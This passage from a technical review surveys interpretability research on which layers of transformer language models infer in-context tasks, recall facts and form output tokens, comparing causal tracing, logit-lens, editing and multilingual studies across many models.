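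It is also unclear how much of the task a model has worked out by the point where a task vector is extracted. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. If so, the layers above the insertion point may still have to infer the rule from that combination.

Insertion can also miss task information that is spread over several tokens. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Linear probes could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but vectors that carried the task to a new query formed only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. On two counting tasks, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with 32 examples. The best insertion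 layer was usually near the middle at all three sizes, though it varied between tasks. Li and colleagues tried only every third layer in the two smaller models and every sixth in the largest, so they would not have detected small differences in depth.

### When translation no longer needs its examples

Blocking access to the examples partway through the network avoids the problem of insertion. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave models five example translations and a new sentence to translate, then blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. If a model still translated well, the new sentence's vectors must already have contained whatever the model needed from the examples.

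As the researchers moved the starting layer of the block upwards, translation quality was nearly worthless at first, then rose steeply over a few middle layers, and finally levelled off. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, it levelled off around layer 18 from English to French and layer 14 from French to English. The final version of the study, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, found the corresponding points at layers 16 and 13 of Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers. Quality levelled off at the same layers in the instruction-tuned versions of both models as in the base versions. In two older models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, changing the number of examples did not move the point either.

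GPT-Neo also has 32 layers, but it kept benefiting from the examples until around layer 25, or 78% of depth. When Sia and colleagues switched off attention in one layer at a time, its translations suffered most at layers 10 to 15, so the layers that matter most for picking up the task lie between 31% and 47% of depth. In Llama 7B, the worst damage came at layers 15 to 18, close to where the model stopped benefiting from the examples.

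The levelling-off point shows when the model has copied enough information from the examples. The model might finish working out the task from that information somewhat later.

### Task inference in twelve newer models

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, compared 12 models from seven families without inserting or blocking anything. They used 12 word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating into French, with 20 examples per prompt. At each layer, they averaged the vectors at the token just before the answer to get one vector per task. They then measured how well a blend of these 12 vectors described the vector h from a new prompt:

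R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the best approximation to h that the blend allows and h̄ is the average over all prompts. A value near 1 means that the task accounts for most of what sets h apart from the average. In most models, R² rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and fell towards the output. At the peak layer, the blend picked out the right task among five no better than chance after one example, and at least 97% of the time after four.

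A weakness of this method is that R² falls when other information, such as the answer, enters the vector, even if the task information is unchanged. The peak may therefore mark the point where the answer starts to lower R². Gemma-3-4B's peak is especially doubtful, because ordinary prose with no task also scored 0.38 there.

Simple probes can suggest a very different depth. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), a probe for the task label was most accurate, at close to 90%, in the final layers of GPT-2 Medium. The model could still have worked out the task earlier, because such information usually persists into later layers.

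*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a much deeper model, the 80-layer Llama-3.1 70B, on a task that asks for the word matching a description. The main directions in the vectors changed quickly up to about layers 36–40 and were fairly stable after that.

| Model | Layers | Best or critical layer | Relative depth | Measurement | Source |
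|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 9 | 32% | function vector added, layer preset | Todd and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 15 | 34% | same | Todd and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | 33% | same | Todd and colleagues |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 | 78% | examples no longer needed | Sia and colleagues |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 | 50–67% | same | Sia and colleagues |
| Llama 7B, base and chat | 32 | 18 into French, 14 into English | 56%, 44% | same | Sia and colleagues |
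| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 32 | 16 into French, 13 into English | 50%, 41% | same | Sia and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 13 | 54% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 19 | 68% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 18 | 56% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 16 | 50% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
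| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 32 | 15 | 47% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 in both | 41% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 18 | 53% | peak R², doubtful | Yan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 22 | 61% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 19 | 53% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 36 | 15 | 42% | peak R² | Yan and colleagues |
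| Llama-3.1 70B | 80 | 36–40 | 45–50% | main directions settle | *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* |

### Does the spread fit a fixed fraction?

A fixed relative depth fits the results only loosely. The R² peaks alone run from 41% to 71% of depth, a spread much wider than one layer. Counting layers instead of percentages would not help much. Five of the models that Yan and colleagues tested have 32 layers, and their peaks range from layer 13 to layer 18. Three have 36 layers, with peaks from layer 15 to layer 22. Neither rule can explain differences between models with the same number of layers, so something else, such as training data or other details of the architecture, must account for them.

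A fixed relative depth and a fixed layer number predict the 12 peaks about equally well. Placing each peak at the average relative depth, 53%, misses the true layer by 2.4 layers on average, while guessing layer 17 every time misses by 2.6. The models have between 24 and 36 layers, which is too narrow a range to tell which rule is better.

The Llama 3.1 family offers a wider comparison. In the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking the examples and measuring R² both place task inference at layers 13 to 16, or 41–50% of depth. If the stage occurred at the same layer numbers in the 70-billion-parameter model, it would end by 20% of depth. Instead, that model's main directions keep changing until 45–50%, which is closer to what we would expect if the stage occurred at the same relative depth. However, this evidence comes from only one family, and the larger model's result comes from a different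 kind of measurement.

The levelling-off point also depends on the type of task. Within one model, it comes three or four layers later for translation into French than for translation into English, a difference of 9 to 13 percentage points of depth. Sia and colleagues suggest that English comes earlier because it dominates the training data. They also tested code generation in StarCoder2, which they list as having 30 layers. The point was at layer 19 in the 3-billion-parameter version and layers 20–23 in the 7-billion one, or 63–77% of depth. The difference from translation could be due to the model rather than the task.

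Some inferences can be read from much earlier layers. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one imagined person and read its vectors at layer 6, or 19% of depth. As the statements accumulated, the weight on the right persona rose from a third to 0.95. The model can therefore represent the persona it is supposed to adopt well before the depth at which word tasks peak, though the result doesn't show that layer 6 is the best layer for reading the persona.

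Nearly all of these measurements use prompts that give examples, and the results may not carry over to prompts that give instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that the sets of attention heads they relied on only partly overlapped.

### A sum in the background

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows a task and its result appearing one after the other within a single token. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly" unrelated to arithmetic.

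Among the layers where the lens gives readable results, the lower ones showed "arithmetic" and "math". "Nine", the value of 3², appeared higher up, and "seven" appeared higher still, alongside "answer" and "equals". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the next fragment to be copied. This sequence fits the same-order claim, since the kind of task comes first, then an intermediate result, then the answer, and finally the word the model is about to write. In another test, the model had to silently count the characters in a line, and the lens showed "lines" and "length" before "forty", the correct count.

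These examples are weaker evidence about task inference than about execution. The prompt already included an instruction to evaluate an expression, so "arithmetic" may reflect that wording rather than task inference at that depth. The model could also have calculated "nine" at an earlier token and copied it to a later one.

The same study has firmer evidence for the order of the calculation itself. When (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 was given to Claude Opus 4.5, the lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that each value affected the calculation at the depth where it appeared in the lens output. A calculation with several steps can take up much of the remaining network even after a model has identified the task.

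## Where models recall facts

A model that continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to combine a subject, the Space Needle, with a relation, the city where something stands. The answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights. In the standard account, this takes three steps. Early and middle MLPs add facts about the Space Needle to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention in higher layers then extracts "Seattle" from the name's vector and adds it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Most of the evidence for this account comes from a few GPT models, and the depths look less regular when newer models are included.

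### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found the first step with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. They ran the model on the prompt and saved every vector.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hid what the sentence was about.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but restored one saved vector at one layer and position and let the remaining layers carry on.

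The effect of a vector is the probability it gives back to the right answer:

effect = P("Seattle", noise, one vector restored) − P("Seattle", noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a vector helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, as one would expect of the position that produces the output. The other was the last token of the subject, where the effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points in the sixteenth layer, or 33% of depth. (Meng and colleagues count from 0 and call it layer 15.)

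They then restored the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring ones at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the largest recovery from the group centred on the eighteenth layer (38%), while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around the thirty-third layer (69%).

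To test whether a restored vector helps only by identifying the subject, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the later MLP outputs at the same token to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Evidently, the low-layer vectors help only after the middle MLPs process them, while the higher-layer vectors already contain what those MLPs add. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such change. This test is better evidence for recall in the middle MLPs than the peak is.

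The last subject token is not always important for recall. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive MLP activity occurred at "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" hardly mattered. A study that examines only the last subject token will miss recall in these cases or place it at the wrong depth.

### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which vectors matter, but not when information moves between tokens. To study this movement, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used attention knockout. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several neighbouring layers (nine at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J) and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers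 lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45% at lower layers. The relation had its effect at lower layers than the subject even when the word order changed.

To see what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it. They measured what share of the top 50 tokens, after removing common words, occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share fell by about 88% when they switched off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject token, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention. This gradual addition of facts is called subject enrichment, and it begins in earlier layers than the causal tracing peaks might suggest.

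Only one of those facts answers the prompt. In 68% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one attention block extracted the answer, meaning that it added a vector at the last token whose top word was the model's eventual answer. MLPs did this in 31% of prompts. At the time of extraction by attention, the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy an already prominent word. In about 30% of these extractions, the weights of some attention head linked the subject directly to the answer. Most such heads were in layers 24 to 45, between 50% and 94% of depth. Part of what the model uses to recall a fact may therefore be in late attention layers, so even a single fact may not be stored in one layer.

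### Does recall stay at the same relative depth?

*Evolution of LLM Stages*, an undated project page by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues at Northeastern University's Bau Lab, compares models of different sizes. It reports that causal tracing placed facts at almost the same relative depth in every size. Attention knockout gave a similar result, with information moving from the subject to the last token between about 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

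The project's other comparisons use Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which have 16, 28 and 32 layers. If the knockout used the same models, the transfer would run from about layer 6 to layer 11 in the smallest and from about layer 13 to layer 22 in the largest. These ranges fit a fixed fraction of depth much better than a fixed number of layers. However, the researchers describe their models and data as very limited, and "almost the same" could mean a difference of several layers.

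Their probes could recover the answer in the first layers of the larger models, but only after the halfway point in the smaller ones. Interventions showed that the models did not use the information until seven to nine layers after the probe found it. The depth at which an answer became decodable therefore changed with model size, but the depth at which it moved between tokens did not.

A larger comparison weakens the case for a fixed fraction. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (EMNLP 2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model completed correctly. The table gives the layer where the effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token was most concentrated, counting the first layer as 1. It leaves out the four DeepSeek models, which are Qwen and Llama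 models with further training.

| Model | Layers | MLP effect most concentrated | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 6th layer | 50% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 6th | 25% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 7th | 19% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 16th | 33% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 5th | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 4th | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 4th | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 3rd | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4th | 17% |
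| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 5th | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 7th | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 5th | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 6th | 13% |

In the three Llama models, which are the sizes the Bau Lab project also used, the peak stays at nearly the same layer, but its relative depth falls from 25% to 9%. In the Qwen models with 24 to 36 layers, the peak stays between 17% and 19% of depth, as expected if it occurs at a fixed fraction. At that fraction, the 48-layer Qwen model should peak at the eighth or ninth layer, but it peaks at the sixth. Twelve of the 13 models peak between the third and seventh layers, which looks more like a fixed number of layers from the start than a fixed fraction of depth. The exception is GPT-2 XL, which peaks far outside that range.

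The method may exaggerate this regularity. Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLPs at a time, and no complete group of ten can have its centre below the fifth layer. If Choe and colleagues kept that setting, the group size would push the peaks of very different models towards similar layer numbers, and a complete group would cover ten of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small. A fair test would restore the same fraction of layers in each model.

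Further training seems to have little effect on the peak layer. The four DeepSeek models peaked in the same layer as the models they came from, or one layer later.

### The role of attention in Qwen

Choe and colleagues mainly asked which part of a layer recalls facts. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring attention, as the standard account predicts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model derived from it, restoring early attention blocks also had a large effect, concentrated in the fifth layer. They conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs.

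Their severing test points the other way. It resembles the test by Meng and colleagues: restore a vector, then hold one module's output to its noisy value and see how much of the effect disappears. The losses for each model's most important layers were:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 84% |

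Choe and colleagues reply that information can take another route when one attention block fails, so the small losses understate attention's role. They therefore switched off the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Losing early attention this way substantially reduced that count in the two Qwen-based models. This supports a role for attention, but it doesn't explain the 84% loss when MLPs are severed. The results fit best if Qwen models need both early attention and early MLPs.

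The role of early attention is less certain. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* noted strong early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and suggested that models with fewer layers have to gather a name's tokens in one or two steps. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) likewise attributes the effect in GPT-J to recognising the name, since a severing test suggested that attention was not important for recalling facts about it. The Qwen result would then reflect detokenization, the joining of word fragments, more than recall. Choe and colleagues tested this with 100 sentences whose subjects were a single token. The early attention effect persisted in both Qwen-based models, so joining fragments can't be the whole explanation.

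The models don't divide consistently by family either. In Llama 3.2 3B, switching off early attention did the most damage, as in Qwen, while the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. No difference in MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type or vocabulary size explained the pattern.

### Answers that surface only at the end

All these methods place the start of recall in the lower half of the network. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, reports what looks like the opposite: factual answers appear abruptly at the very end, an effect Gao calls Late Crystallization. The test applies the logit lens at every layer and records the first layer where the first token of the correct answer enters the top ten. It uses 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The share of answers that never entered the top ten before the final layer was:

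| Model | Layers | Never in the top ten before the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% |

Gao gives the overall range as 26.8% to 93.4%, but in some places gives slightly lower figures for Llama and Mistral. Gao describes the study as covering models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but used the two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.4 billion, only for causal tracing and related tests.

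In that tracing study, patching suggests that recall happens near the first layers, while the logit lens suggests it happens near the last. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring the first layer's MLP output recovered the answer best for all eight prompts tested. Qwen2.5-0.5B behaved similarly, with smaller peaks a few layers higher. These early effects may only mean that the restored output identifies the subject.

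Both can be right, because a fact can be present and in use long before the logit lens reveals it. In the Space Needle prompt, the lower layers hold "Seattle" among the facts at the name's last token, so a lens applied to the prompt's last token can't find it. A lens applied to the name would probably miss it too, because the answer ranks only about 1,000th there when attention extracts it. Even at the prompt's last token, the logit lens can miss the answer until the model has converted it into output coordinates. This may be why the logit lens found "Paris" so much later than the Jacobian lens in the *JLence* experiments.

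This explanation probably doesn't account for all of Gao's result, because Gao's test doesn't require the model to give the correct answer. Geva and colleagues and Choe and colleagues, by contrast, kept only facts that their models completed correctly. Gao counts answers that never emerge as emerging in the final layer, which raises the average depth of emergence. Gao puts that average between 82% and 98% in the six models. Many answers may never emerge, since Qwen2.5-7B preferred the true answer to the false ones on only 22% of the questions.

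Gao checked the result with a tuned lens, which gave almost the same share for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.7%. A mismatch of directions alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. But a tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it too will miss a correct answer that the model won't give. The first token is also a poor marker when the answer is a whole sentence, since it may be a word such as "The".

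The control task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, is only partly convincing. The share fell to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, which Gao takes as evidence that late emergence is specific to facts. But it was still 49.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and Pythia and Gemma could not do the task. Sentiment labels also come from a very small set of words, which makes it easier for the right one to reach the top ten.

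A model's depth does not determine the share, whatever the share measures. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, but the share was 85.9% in the base version and 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version. Gao suggests that the type of attention explains the differences between families, and that Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a token can attend, allows earlier emergence. No experiment has tested this by varying only the type of attention.

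### The editing objection

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME on this idea. It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which stands for its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

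W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying out gives W′k = v, so the Space Needle's key now returns the new value. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the changes to other keys' values small. In GPT-2 XL, edits at about layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effect, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm their tracing results.

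Their comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before).

Hase and colleagues found support for the objection: edits at a layer generally didn't work better for facts that tracing places there. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results explained another 0.1%. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and other variants, with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an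 additional 3.2%.

Defenders of tracing have several replies. Hase and colleagues themselves argue that the two methods measure different things. Tracing finds where a representation carries information about the fact, while editing finds where a change can override it. Because each layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact, in which case we would expect edits to succeed at many layers.

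Tracing also correctly identified the token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This ceiling probably doesn't fully explain the result, which also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits by their effect on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects.

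Under this objection, tracing still measures where information is, but successful edits are not independent evidence for the tracing results, because a layer where edits succeed may have had no special part in recalling the original fact.

A single peak layer may describe few of a model's facts well, which is a separate problem for any claim about relative depth. ROME and a related method edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9 (14–32% of depth), but tracing individual facts placed many of them at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, which together span 4–71%. Some of that spread may come from the choice of token, because Hase and colleagues took the strongest effect at any position. Even so, the variation between facts within GPT-J is wider than most of the differences between models in Choe and colleagues' comparison.

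### Recall during training

The parts of a model involved in recall also change as it learns. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. They tested 160 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the directors of films. For each token the model produced, they worked backwards from the output and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. The remaining heads and MLPs form a circuit.

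The number of active heads rose from 113 (11% of the total) in the first snapshot to 423 (41%) in the finished model. At first, nearly all of them were general heads, which contributed to tokens throughout the sentence. The number of heads that contributed only to the answers of particular facts grew from 11 to 99, and this group's membership changed most. Its overlap between the last snapshot and the finished model, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.2. This turnover happened between about 838 billion and 2.7 trillion tokens of training.

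The model performed well long before the circuit settled. It reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 100 billion tokens, and on facts about people's names after about 290 billion. Many answer-specific heads that were active at those points had a different role, or no role, by the end of training.

Heads in the early and late layers switched roles often, while those in layers 10 to 18, roughly a third to just over halfway up, were comparatively stable. MLPs changed less than heads, so they might provide a steady base for recall. But Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as one unit, although it contains thousands of neurons, and used a higher threshold for it than for a head. Both choices could make the MLPs look more stable and more general than they are.

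Stable roles in the middle layers are consistent with recall staying at the same depth throughout training, but the study did not trace where each fact was stored in each snapshot. It does show that further training can change which individual heads are involved in recall, even when the model still gives the same answers.

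## Where models form their output

A model that has retrieved "Seattle" still has to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary. Output formation is this change from representing content, such as a city or the result of a sum, to selecting the next token. Studies that locate it mostly apply a lens at the last token of the prompt, but they report three different depths:

1. The depth of first appearance is the lowest layer at which the lens's top token is the one the model finally chooses.
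2. The settling depth is the lowest layer from which the top token no longer changes.
3. The sharpening depth is where probability concentrates on a few tokens. The usual measure is entropy, H(ℓ) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the lens gives a token after layer ℓ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 15 bits if 32,000 tokens share it equally.

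If the top tokens at five successive layers are "the", "Seattle", "Tacoma", "Seattle" and "Seattle", the answer appears at the second layer and settles at the fourth. Sharpening can come before either, because a lens can give a high probability to the wrong token.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured where the top-ranked token settled, or stopped changing, in six open models with 24 to 36 layers. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. Entropy fell earlier, around the middle layers, so the models narrowed down the likely tokens well before the top one settled. Like Gao's late-appearing facts, these figures come from the logit lens, which tends to show answers late. Llama's figure may also be low because repeated text is easy to predict. In one run of 2,048 tokens,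 the model fell into a short cycle and used only 45 different tokens.

Published labels don't always match the definitions above. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) call their measure settling depth, but it captures first appearance. Their formula takes the first layer at which the lens's probabilities come close to the final ones, even if they move away again afterwards.

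### From "flower" to "花"

Output formation is easiest to see when a model must express a concept in a language other than the main one in its training data. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers, whose training text was about 90% English. One task showed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. Other tasks were to repeat a Chinese word or to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so the logit lens gave one probability for "花" and one for "flower" at each layer.

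In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and shot up in the last five layers. For translation in the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Relative depth | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
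|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 50% | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy, E, measures how far a vector h points in directions that the unembedding reads. If u and u′ stand for the unembedding's vectors for individual tokens, then

E² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens).

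Sharpening happened about 30 layers before the switch to the right word. The low token energy in between indicates that most of the vector had no direct bearing on the next token. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because of the training data, and that the last layers turn a concept into a word of the required language. They don't conclude that the model first translates into English. This late switch resembles the one in the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic calls the "motor" layers, where the next word fragment replaced the silent sum.

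### How English is the middle phase?

Later studies found that the English phase depends on the word, the model and the method. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English at intermediate layers, but articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya, whose training covered 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, for which the researchers list English as the only language.

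Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same vectors in three ways. The logit lens gave English much more weight than the tuned lens did, but a tuned lens can hide an English phase, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. The third method, which did not use the vocabulary, estimated a vector's language from where each language's vectors usually lie at that layer. It also showed less English than the logit lens.

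In translation, English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, where the target language also rose in earlier layers. The depth at which the output language appears therefore seems to depend partly on the mix of languages in the training data.

*When Meanings Meet* (2026) cites causal evidence for the shared concepts themselves. Clément Dumas and colleagues patched concepts across languages and demonstrated representations that don't belong to any one language.

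Qwen3-32B often solved a problem but replied in the wrong language. With English instructions and questions in the target language, only 8% of its replies on one benchmark were in the right language. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) intervened on the last step by training just the final layers, which hold 3–5% of the parameters. This raised the figure to over 98%, about the same as training the whole model. The final layers can therefore control the output language, though, as with edited facts, other layers may have determined it before this training. BLOOM-7.1B, the other model in the study, showed no bias towards English.

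### Early guesses and later revisions

Models also form provisional predictions when processing English text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages. After Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of cases in the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early common tokens and nearly all the rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine". A common word is the best guess when little context is available.

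The guess may come from the lens rather than the model, since a tuned lens tends to favour common tokens at low layers. Gupta and colleagues trained a lens that updated on the most frequent token 1,000 times less often, and that token still dominated the lens's early-layer predictions. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but it doesn't show that later layers use the common token as a starting point.

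The depth of first appearance also varied with the type of token. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers:

| Token the model finally predicts | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about layer 5 (16%) | about layer 5 (16%) |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about layer 20 (63%) | about layer 20 (63%) |
| One-token factual answer | layer 15 (47%) | layer 20 (63%) |
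| First token of a longer factual answer | layer 25 (78%) | layer 25 (78%) |

For three-token answers, Pythia reached the first token at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

The layer number for determiners is probably too low. If a lens shows "the" in early layers for most passages, it will match the model's output early whenever that output is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each token reached a given rank for the last time, and function words still came before content words. The order of the two word types is therefore more reliable than the layer number.

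For multiple-choice questions, they found that the letters A to D rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model then chose among them in the second half. An experiment that didn't rely on a lens also supports the idea that the model settles what kind of answer to give before it settles which one. The researchers took the vector at the answer position from a film-review question, whose possible answers were "positive" and "negative", and patched it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. Pythia still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

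### Longer chains of reasoning

If some tokens need more layers than others, harder questions might too. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this with family stories. In a two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. The researchers generated 100 stories of each length and applied the logit lens to models with 12 to 48 layers.

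In every model, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, which were among the largest models tested, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length, but those models gave so few correct answers that a difference would be hard to detect.

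In almost all the models, family words lost some probability in the last layers and entropy rose again. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where a blank often ranked first. Curth and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the prompt and the model's chat format. A study that recorded only the first appearance of the right answer would have missed the later drop in accuracy.

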